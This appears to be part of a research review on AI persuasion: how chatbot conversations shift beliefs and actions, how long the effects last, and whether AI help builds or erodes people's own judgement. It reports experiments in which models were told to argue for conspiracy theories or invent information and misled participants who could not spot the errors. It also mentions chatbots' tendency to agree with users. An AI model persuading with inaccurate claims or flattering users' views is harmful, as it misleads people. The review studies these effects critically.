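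The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, how far opinions moved correlated closely with the number of claims, and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

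Participants mostly could not tell when the claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

An AI that tries to supply more facts may also get more of them wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the most effective of eight instructions was to emphasise facts and evidence. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of the claims made under that instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. But when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told another model to invent information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. The errors may therefore be a side effect of making many claims rather than the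 reason the AI is persuasive.

These results don't mean that people can't evaluate evidence. Participants had only a short conversation, with dozens of unfamiliar claims and little opportunity to check them, and people with more time and a search engine might do much better. But a person's beliefs can become more accurate after one conversation and less accurate after another with no change in their reasoning skill, so the change in belief is weak evidence of how well they reason.

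After the pro-conspiracy conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its original level. The person who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. This is encouraging evidence that the damage can be undone, but weaker evidence of good judgement, because people had again moved towards whichever AI had most recently given them facts.

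### How long the changes last

Researchers have followed up the effects after anything from ten days to ten months, with very different results.

| Study | Topic | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Roughly all |
| Corbett and Tangen | Psychology myths | 2 months | About 55% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
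| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Political issues | 5–10 months | About 14% |

The last row comes from 2,782 people the researchers contacted again in September 2026, most often about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Little of either effect remained, but the AI's did not fade proportionally faster.

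The two political studies both recruited British adults online and measured agreement with political positions, so much of the difference between their results could be due to how long after the conversation they measured opinions. But the passage of time cannot explain why belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, while political opinions had moved more than halfway back after one.

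How long a change in belief lasts may depend on the subject. An opinion about taxes or immigration depends on many considerations, including values, and people keep hearing arguments from both sides. They may forget the few points a ten-minute conversation adds to one side, or hear replies to them. A conspiracy theory can depend on a handful of supposed clues. Once someone has accepted an ordinary explanation for the strangest one, they may only need to remember that an explanation exists. No experiment here tested this directly, and the psychology myths are a partial counterexample. Like conspiracy theories, they are factual claims, and Corbett and Tangen adapted the same dialogue to correct them, yet the effect shrank by almost half.

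That shrinkage depends on how one measures it. Among people who completed every survey, average belief in the AI dialogue group fell from 91 to 52 and had risen only to 57 two months later, so they kept most of the change from their starting point. But the control group, whose conversations had nothing to do with the myths, fell from 85 after the conversation to 75, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 33 points to 18. Some decline is expected when researchers pick each person's strongest belief, because a very high rating is often partly a fluke and the next one tends to be lower. Two studies can therefore report different retention simply because one compares people with their earlier selves and the other compares them with a control group.

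The effect was still detectable in follow-ups months later, which makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But the lasting change was in people's answers to a question they had already discussed with the AI. Whether they also became more sceptical of other conspiracy theories, and whether open-minded people changed more, are separate questions.

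### Changing beliefs and changing behaviour

People may change their minds without acting differently, or vice versa. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, studied both beliefs and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament. They could then sign a real petition by entering their names and email addresses on a separate website.

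The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differed detectably from zero.

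In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue again worked well for changing attitudes. It was among the best of the eight strategies at raising support but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16 points compared with an average of 20 for the others. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause. Behaviour changed mostly among existing supporters, so the AI may have pushed many of the signers to act on a view they already held.

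A correlation based on eight or 15 points is imprecise, and the strategies didn't differ much in how many signatures they produced. The finding is also about versions of the AI, not individuals, so it doesn't show that a person's beliefs have no bearing on what they do. In the conspiracy experiments, people whose beliefs moved further did tend to change what they would post online, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.41.

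Those posts show another difference between belief and behaviour. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people, before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Average belief moved by similar amounts whether the AI argued for or against the theory. But when the AI argued against it, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued in favour, the share rose by at most nine points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

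People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. This would fit Mercier and Sperber's view that people judge arguments better when the outcome matters to them. If so, participants may have been better able to evaluate the AI's evidence than their private ratings suggest. But no participant published anything, and caution about posting a claim doesn't show that someone checked it.

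### AI compared with human deliberation

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. When people ask a chatbot about a policy, it usually has no assigned side, and there may be no correct answer to judge their new opinion against. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the AI's influence with that of a process many people already consider fair.

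Their standard is the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a representative group of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they survey the group again. The idea is that people can accept this as a good way to change opinions without agreeing on which opinions should result.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models. Most discussed a set of the proposals, for about ten minutes on average, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers gave the models no side to argue for.

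Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it. About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had much the same effect, even though people rated some considerably more enjoyable and accurate than others.

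Deliberation in the polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale, but the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged (+0.03). Overall, opinions became slightly more spread out after talking with the AI, whereas they had become less so after deliberation. That increase was not clearly larger than in the control group (*p* = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that the AI did not reduce polarisation than that it increased it.

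One possible reason is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Democrats in a deliberative poll have to listen to Republicans, whereas a chatbot may help each side build a better case for what it already thinks. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Iordanou and Kuhn's pupils likewise gained less from talking only with classmates who agreed with them.

Hewitt and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the agreement between AI and the polls. Two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons, so the result does not show that people deliberated with the chatbot. Deliberative polls have biases too, since somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. All the data came from the United States, and some of the polls may already be out of date, especially on AI. A chatbot could also give people accurate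 information that the poll's participants never received, in which case a different result would be an improvement. For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

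## Do persuaded people judge new claims better?

Few researchers have tested whether people who give up a false belief after talking with an AI get better at recognising other false claims. In the most direct attempt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had people check news items with a chatbot over a month. Others have followed up with people after a debunking dialogue to ask about different conspiracy theories.

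### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 American and British adults through three sessions, two weeks apart. Each news item was a picture with a headline. Half the items were real news, and AI had generated the rest. A session took about 40 minutes:

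1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed each of the four with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges per item.
3. They judged the same four items again.
4. They judged four new items alone.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search Google and examine the picture, and had instructions adapted from the debunking dialogue. It tried to change participants' minds when they were wrong and supported their judgment when they were right. Rani and colleagues started with 55 items and dropped the six that the chatbot misjudged, so its advice was unusually reliable.

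| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same items, after discussing them compared with before | +22.4 in week 0, +15.3 in week 2, +26.1 in week 4 |
| New items alone at the end of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 (95% interval about −24 to −7) |
| Items alone at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. People who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and people who started out right kept theirs in 99%.

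Participants did not get better at judging news without the chatbot. Their accuracy at the end of the session fell by 15.3 points over the month. This decline was almost entirely in spotting fake news, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news barely changed. Accuracy at the start of the session fell by 6.8 points, which is not statistically significant.

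The paper reproduces a conversation that suggests one reason people learned so little. The participant was judging a fake item about the World Economic Forum and already thought it was probably fake. The chatbot explained what the forum does, who founded it and what it has achieved. The participant's confidence rose from 60% to 75%, but the chatbot never pointed out anything in the picture or headline that marked it as fake.

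### Lost skill, or a bad end to the session?

If people had lost a skill, they should have lacked it at the start of a session as well as at the end. The test at the start measures lasting change better, because people took it two weeks after last using the chatbot, whereas they took the test at the end right after about 36 exchanges with it. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or mental fatigue explains at least part of the steeper fall on the end test, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

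Both explanations are plausible. After a long stretch in which a chatbot has done the checking, people may look less closely at a picture, or they may just want to finish. Tiredness would have lowered scores in week 0 too, so it can explain a decline only if the task had become more tiresome by the third session. That could easily have happened, since participants were repeating it for $8 each time. The rate at which they expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month, which could mean they were relying on it more. But the researchers measured agreement by counting words such as "okay" and "sure", which bored people also use.

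The difference between the two tests may be due to chance. Only one of the falls is significant, but this doesn't establish that one is larger than the other. The gap between them is 8.5 points, with an interval from about −4 to +21 in a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. The study is therefore compatible with no lasting loss and with a lasting loss of 15 points. It gives little evidence that people got better.

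Press accounts mostly missed this distinction. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons, 2026), from MIT's own news service, reports that unassisted accuracy fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started". But the 15-point figure compares the end of the last session with the end of the first, when people had already used the chatbot. Compared with before they had used it, the measured fall was 6.8 points, and the true fall may have been zero. *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* (Mansoor) describes a loss of general thinking skills, which the study did not measure. *AI's impact on cognitive ability* (Cramer) says that people become less capable the more they let AI think for them, but all the participants had the same three sessions, so the experiment did not compare heavier and lighter use.

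The journalists had some excuse, because the paper's abstract warns that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". MIT Media Lab's summary for general readers, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, is more careful and says that performance declined immediately after people used the AI.

Conner-Simons also compares the finding with satnavs weakening people's sense of direction. But that kind of deskilling comes from disuse, and participants can't have lost much practice in three sessions over a month, each of which gave them eight items to judge alone.

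### Problems with the design

The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so accuracy may have fallen for some reason other than the chatbot, such as boredom.

Accuracy may also have fallen because the later items were harder. The researchers distributed 49 items across the three sessions, so people saw different fakes in week 4 than in week 0. If a few of the later fakes were unusually convincing, accuracy would have dropped even if no one had used a chatbot. The statistical model adjusts for differences between people but not between items. Each person also judged only four new items at the end of a session, two of them fake, so a fall of 15 points is about 0.6 of an item per person.

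The researchers recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, so dropout did not cause the decline. However, people who stay for a month may respond to a chatbot differently from those who leave.

The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile. If 67 people judge four items in each of three sessions, they make 804 judgements at each stage (before, with and after the AI). The paper reports 1,512 per stage and does not explain the difference. People also judged two items they had seen before in weeks 2 and 4, but including those would raise the total for the last stage only to 1,072. The test of the 15-point fall seems to use about 657 judgements, which is plausible if the researchers excluded items that people recognised, as they say they did. The 7,203 exchanges with the chatbot are also consistent with 67 people.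 So the main result may well rest on the right data, and others can check this because Rani and colleagues have made their dataset public.

The unaided test could also have missed a useful skill. One participant said the AI had taught them to cross-check a story against many credible sources, but according to the chatbot's instructions, users could not look anything up. If this also applied to the test, someone who had learned to check other sources could not have shown it.

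### Did the chatbot's questions help?

Rani and colleagues also looked at whether the chatbot's tactics were linked to how well people detected fakes afterwards. They had a language model label these tactics, such as asking guiding questions or giving the answer away at the start.

Guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?", correlated with better unaided accuracy after the conversation (0.29) but slightly worse accuracy while the chatbot was helping (−0.18). Follow-up questions that probed people's answers had a weaker correlation with later accuracy (0.19), too small to distinguish from zero. Questions about how confident people were correlated with worse accuracy afterwards (−0.42).

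These correlations are weak evidence for MIT Media Lab's conclusion that how people use AI matters, beyond whether they use it, though the conclusion may be true. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversation, when the chatbot had not yet said anything about the items. Rani and colleagues think this may reflect learning over the four weeks. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot treated people differently depending on their first answer. It received that answer before it wrote anything and was meant to persuade people who were wrong, which may have led it to give them facts instead of asking questions.

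The percentages in the paper also imply that the correlations rest on only 48 cases, although the study had 67 people and about 800 conversations. Guiding questions appeared in 40 of the 48, so the result depends on comparing those 40 with the other eight. It is also one of dozens of correlations and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047), so it could easily be a fluke. To find out whether the questions help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots that do or don't ask them.

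### Spillover to other conspiracy theories

Debunking might improve judgement in a way that a test with news pictures would not detect. Someone who has seen one conspiracy theory refuted may be more careful with the next.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each attack, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the first study and 1,042 in the second. Some had a debunking dialogue, some read a list of facts, and some talked with an AI about cats and dogs. The debunking dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theories by about seven points out of 100, compared with the conversation about pets.

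The Trump dialogues are particularly relevant to reasoning because hardly anyone knew anything about the gunman's motives. The AI relied less on facts than it did in dialogues about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked questions and told people to look for credible sources. People could apply that advice to other events.

Two months later, a gunman hid on Trump's property in what prosecutors charged as a second assassination attempt. The researchers asked 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the control group's odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52, 95% interval 0.31 to 0.84). If half of the control group believed this, about 34% of the debunking group would have. The result was similar for the belief that most people would never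 learn the truth (odds ratio 0.48).

This is a large difference two months after a seven-minute conversation. But the researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and the second event closely resembled the first, so someone who had accepted that a lone gunman and poor security could explain one attack on Trump could apply the same explanation to the other.

The Kirk study had a more demanding follow-up, which the researchers did preregister. About a month after the conversations, they asked 872 of the believers about a shooting and arson attack at a Mormon church in Michigan. The debunked group's suspicion of a conspiracy was only 0.5 points lower, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 higher. The debunked group also scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics. After the researchers adjusted for who had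 returned to the survey, this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant. A small effect is still plausible, because their larger 2024 study found a clear fall of 2.5 points in such beliefs.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also found that people who had changed their minds more about Kirk were somewhat less suspicious about the church attack. About 12% of the earlier change carried over. They call this only suggestive because they did not randomly assign how much each person changed.

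Even a clear spillover would not show that people were reasoning better. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people believed less in conspiracy theories the AI had not mentioned after it argued against a different one, and believed more in them after it argued in favour. This result was exploratory and measured straight after the conversation, so the upward spillover may not last. But an AI that supplied false evidence for a conspiracy presumably didn't teach people to weigh evidence. It may just have made them more suspicious in general, and debunking may make people less so.

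The follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk studies did not include real conspiracies alongside imaginary ones, so they could not measure how well people tell well-supported suspicions from baseless ones. A person who had begun to dismiss every such claim would have scored as well as one who had learned to examine them.

### Did debunking make people more open-minded?

Debunking might also change people's habits of thought. About 12 days after the first experiment in the 2024 conspiracy study, participants answered six questions about open-minded thinking, including whether they agreed that "what you believe to be true is more important than evidence against your beliefs". Costello, Pennycook and Rand report in *Just the Facts* that the 365 people who had the debunking dialogue scored almost the same as the 258 controls (*d* = 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.20).

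So a large or even moderate change in how people describe their own thinking is unlikely. At the top of the interval, the average person in the debunking group would outscore about 58% of the control group. There could still be a smaller improvement, or a change in behaviour that a questionnaire would miss. One short conversation is also unlikely to change a decades-old habit, so the result is weak evidence about what months of such conversations might do.

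Open-mindedness may matter more as a cause of belief change than as a result of it. The dialogue lowered people's belief by about 3.7 points more for each standard deviation higher they scored on the open-mindedness scale. Even in people one standard deviation below average, it lowered belief by about 12 points. People answered the scale's questions after the dialogue, but the debunked group scored no higher than the controls, which suggests that changing their minds did not lead people to describe themselves as more open-minded.

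### Warning people about persuasion

If talking with a persuasive AI does little to improve judgement, telling people what such an AI can do might work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 3,208 Americans. Some participants received a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked with an AI that tried to shift their political views, usually away from the position they already held.

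In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced its influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and the warning reduced its influence by 3.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Also telling some people in that experiment which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. Across both experiments, warnings cut persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), or about two points.

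Trust in generative AI was only 0.8 points out of 100 lower among people who saw the warning than in the control group, with an interval from 2.4 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion specifically, rather than making them distrust AI in general.

It does not follow that people judged the arguments better. The result would be the same if they had given less weight to everything the chatbot said in that conversation, good or bad, without changing their opinion of AI as a whole. The first experiment compared emotional appeals with factual ones. If the warning had helped people weigh arguments, it might have protected them more against the emotional appeals, but its effect did not vary detectably across topics and types of appeal.

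To test judgement, researchers could give people the same warning before they talk with either an accurate AI or a misleading one. If the warning sharpened their judgement, it would reduce the misleading AI's influence more than the accurate AI's. A warning that reduced both equally would also stop people from correcting false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand did not vary the AI's accuracy and leave this question to future work.

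Telling people in advance that an AI will try to change their minds may weaken its effect less when the AI has good evidence. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave this warning in their debunking experiments, the fall in belief was only about 1.8 points smaller than usual, whereas halving the effect would have made it about 5.5 points smaller. But the topics and wording differed from those in the political experiments, and the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger that only just includes a halving.

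## Laboratory experiments that give people an AI and then take it away

Rani and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the fall in their participants' accuracy the chatbot caused, because nobody in their study did the same tasks without one. Several laboratory experiments have included such a group. Researchers let some people use an AI for a few minutes, take it away, and compare their performance on the next few problems with that of people who never had it.

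### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three of these experiments online with 1,222 people in the United States (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). The work has since passed peer review, according to Live Science (*10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*).

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while the control group worked alone throughout. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right result. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three problems. People in both groups could skip any problem, and they saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong.

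| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved (AI group / control) | Test problems skipped (AI group / control) | Gap in solving, in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| Second fractions experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading experiment | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

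The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. A person who couldn't do fractions could easily solve three with GPT-5, but not without it. As a result, they dropped six of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the control group, which removed many of the control group's weakest members. If none of the dropped people would have solved a single test problem, the full groups would have averaged about 55% with AI and 54% without, and the gap would disappear. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed the second experiment to fix it.

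This time, 667 people first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded 41 people from each group based on those problems. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to six percentage points, which is less than a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test. It is still unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.019), and it was about the same size among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was not significant, so this experiment only weakly supports the claim that AI makes people give up sooner.

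Another weakness is that one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also a practice problem in both fractions experiments, according to the paper's appendix. People in the control group had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier, or had seen the solution after getting it wrong. Some may have remembered that the answer was 11/20, and people tend to remember an answer better when they have produced it. Part of the gap could therefore come from remembering one answer rather than from skill with fractions.

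The reading experiment used new passages in its test and came closer to measuring what this report calls reasoning skill. Each question presented two short texts that disagreed and asked how one writer would respond to the other. In one question, an analyst finds that a new bus lane would slow most commuters down in its first year, while two economists argue that cities take several years to adapt. The right answer is that the economists would want to know whether the slowdown lasts. After five practice questions, the AI group's solve rate on the three test questions was 13 percentage points lower than the control group's. The AI group also skipped more questions, though the researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

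This was the smallest of the three experiments. The control group, but not the AI group, also saw a sidebar with tips for reading questions, such as looking for the one detail that makes a choice wrong. A few tips probably don't help adults much, but they could account for some of the difference between the groups.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

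| How people said they used the AI | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped | Change in solving since the easy problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked for answers did clearly worse. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to the AI, and people chose how to use it, so the result doesn't show that asking for hints protects people from harm.

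The people who ignored the AI practised alone, just as the control group did, yet they scored 12 percentage points higher on the test. The AI can hardly have caused this difference, since they didn't use it. More likely, people who choose not to ask an AI for answers are better at fractions or more willing to work at them. By the same reasoning, people who ask it for answers may be people who would have tried less hard anyway.

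All four groups had done similarly well on the easy problems, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they started with similar skill and motivation. But three one-step problems are a crude measure of skill, and an even cruder measure of how hard someone will try when the work gets tedious. People also described their use of the AI after the test, when they may have had a sense of how well they had done. Liu and colleagues say these differences are not necessarily causal.

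The random assignment supports only the six-point average difference. If having the AI available had no effect on the 12% who ignored it, the average difference among those who used it was about seven points, less than the 12-point gap between answer-seekers and the control group.

### Missed practice, or less effort?

The control group did 11 or 12 practice problems with feedback, while many people in the AI group did hardly any. This explains the result more simply than a loss of skill, since people don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. In the terms used earlier, this would be dependence through missed practice. Liu and colleagues had no group that did something unrelated instead, so they can't say whether the AI users got worse or just failed to improve. Scores fell 11 points among people who asked the AI for answers, but that doesn't settle the question, because two of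 the three test problems were harder than anything in the pretest.

But people also seem to have tried less. The researchers counted skipped problems as unsolved, and in each experiment the extra skipping in the AI group equals about half of the gap in solving. The scores therefore partly measure willingness to try, though effort doesn't necessarily explain half the effect, because some of the people who skipped a problem would have got it wrong anyway.

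People had little reason to make an effort, because the researchers told them they would be paid the same amount however many problems they solved. Someone who has just been given a dozen answers may reasonably decide not to multiply fractions by hand for no extra pay. The control group had no extra incentive either, so the flat pay can't explain the gap on its own. But with so little at stake, a difference in mood or motivation could easily affect the scores, and that difference might disappear if a grade or a job depended on the result.

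People may also have been annoyed at losing the tool. A personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, argues that the experiments show what psychologists call extinction, which is how people and animals behave just after a reward stops coming. The post is dismissive and has no data, but the objection is reasonable, because losing three worked examples is not much like losing a machine that does the work. Similarly, Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people think a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Testing people the next day would help separate a passing reaction from a lasting one, but Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately.

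### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool in some rooms but not in others. Everyone then answered five questions without AI. About a week later, they came back to answer ten new questions and write another essay on the same topic, again without AI.

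The students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher on the first questions than the control group, which averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, which is also 0.27 SD because scores on the longer test were less spread out. Only about two-thirds of them had used AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Both results are statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.034 and 0.027).

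The essays are harder to interpret. Students who had AI available wrote only slightly better essays than the control group, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But a week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the students who had previously been allowed to use it scored higher on two of the five qualities graded, by 0.30 SD for style and clarity and 0.26 SD for relevance to the question. Their overall rating was 0.20 SD higher, which was not significant. These results are encouraging, but with so many ratings it would not be surprising if one or two were high by chance.

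Cheating may have inflated the immediate gain. Based on what supervisors saw and students admitted, about 5% of the control group broke the rules on the first test, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the immediate gain. Cheating on that test can't directly explain why those students were still ahead a week later.

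These students mostly gained knowledge. The later questions were new but covered the same topic, and someone who has learned how carbon capture works doesn't necessarily reason better about anything else. The second essay is closer to a test of reasoning because students had to analyse the topic from a new angle, but Contractor and Reyes did not test them on a topic they hadn't studied.

Contractor and Reyes also looked at how students used the AI, based on chat records rather than students' own accounts. About half of the users worked with it, for example by asking it to explain ideas, and about a third had it do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote essays 0.54 SD better than the control group's while they had the AI, but that advantage was gone a week later, when they worked without it. Unlike the answer-seekers in the fractions experiment, they did no worse than the control group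 on the later test (the estimated effect was +0.19 SD, with a wide margin of error). The students had chosen how to use the AI here too, so this comparison has the same weakness.

### What separates the two designs

The most important difference between the experiments is probably how closely the AI's work matched what the test measured. GPT-5 did the same operations that people later had to do alone. In the undergraduate experiment, the AI did some of the writing, but the test was about facts. Students who were allowed AI spent a smaller share of their time writing (by about five percentage points) and a larger share reading and searching. So they handed over work that may have taught them little about the topic and spent more of their time on work that taught them about it. This fits the view that the effect of offloading depends on which part of a task the tool takes over.

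The students also had more to learn. Before they started, they got only 30% of questions about their topic right, while most people in the fractions experiments could already do simple fractions. A chatbot's explanations are more useful to someone who has never heard of CRISPR than to someone who already knows how to do fractions and mainly needs practice.

Participants' incentives also differed. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer, with prizes of $100. Students also gained little by hurrying, because they could not leave early, whereas people doing a short online task for a fixed payment benefit from finishing sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result is about how much students learn in a given amount of time. If students at home use AI to finish sooner and then do something else, they may learn less overall.

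Because the two designs differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Some would be easy to test, for instance by repeating the fractions experiment with a reward for correct answers and a second test the next day.

Neither result is an outlier. Contractor and Reyes compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments. Those 22 estimates average a gain of 0.18 SD but vary widely. The losses often come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Bastani and colleagues' trial in high-school mathematics.

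### Board games: better with AI, no different without it

In Othello, two players place discs on a board, flip any opposing discs they trap between their own, and try to finish with the most. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 111 people play the end of one game with help from GPT-5.5 and then play two similar endings alone. Another 100 people played all three endings without AI. No one in either group considered themselves a skilled player. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the best move each time and told it to coach the players, but to reveal the move if asked.

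With the AI, people finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 without it. When they played alone, they averaged 0.25 more discs than people who had never had the AI, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to +1.09. That is roughly −0.19 to +0.36 SD, so the AI could have done some good or a little harm, including a loss nearly as large as the one in the second fractions experiment. Yet the people who had used the AI thought more highly of their own solo play than the others did of theirs.

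How people talked to the AI did predict how they played later without it. Those who more often explained their own thinking to it did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who more often asked it for the next move did worse (−0.22). Asking for the next move was associated with better results while the AI was available, but people who did well with the AI tended to do worse without it (−0.31).

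One player's first message was "Where?!" and the next four were all "now?", in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. The player narrowly won that game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 without the AI. Another player proposed a square and, when the AI warned about the corner next to it, replied that White couldn't take that corner. The AI explained that White could take it along a diagonal. The player hadn't known that diagonals counted. This player finished with 41 discs, then averaged 36 without the AI, which tied for the best result in the study. If the player had only asked for moves, the misunderstanding might never have come up.

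People who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.8 discs more when playing alone than people who had never had the AI. But someone who likes to study the board will probably both talk about it more and learn more from it, whatever the AI does. Li and colleagues adjusted for each person's first move, made before the AI was available, their confidence in that move, and their self-rated skill, and the correlation remained. However, these measures barely predicted how well people played even in the group without AI, so adjusting for them does little to rule out this explanation. An earlier study by the same team with 139 Connect Four players also linked thinking aloud to better play alone, and it has the same limitation.

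Li and colleagues tested one cause directly. When they rewrote players' messages as direct requests for a move, the AI gave the answer more often, and when they rewrote them as questions about the previous move, it described the board more. People can therefore influence what kind of help they get, but it is still unknown whether someone who changed how they asked would also learn more. Asking for answers has now been linked to doing worse later with both fractions and Othello, but people chose how to ask in both comparisons, so finding the link twice doesn't rule out that those who asked for answers already differed from the others.

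### Brain recordings of essay writers

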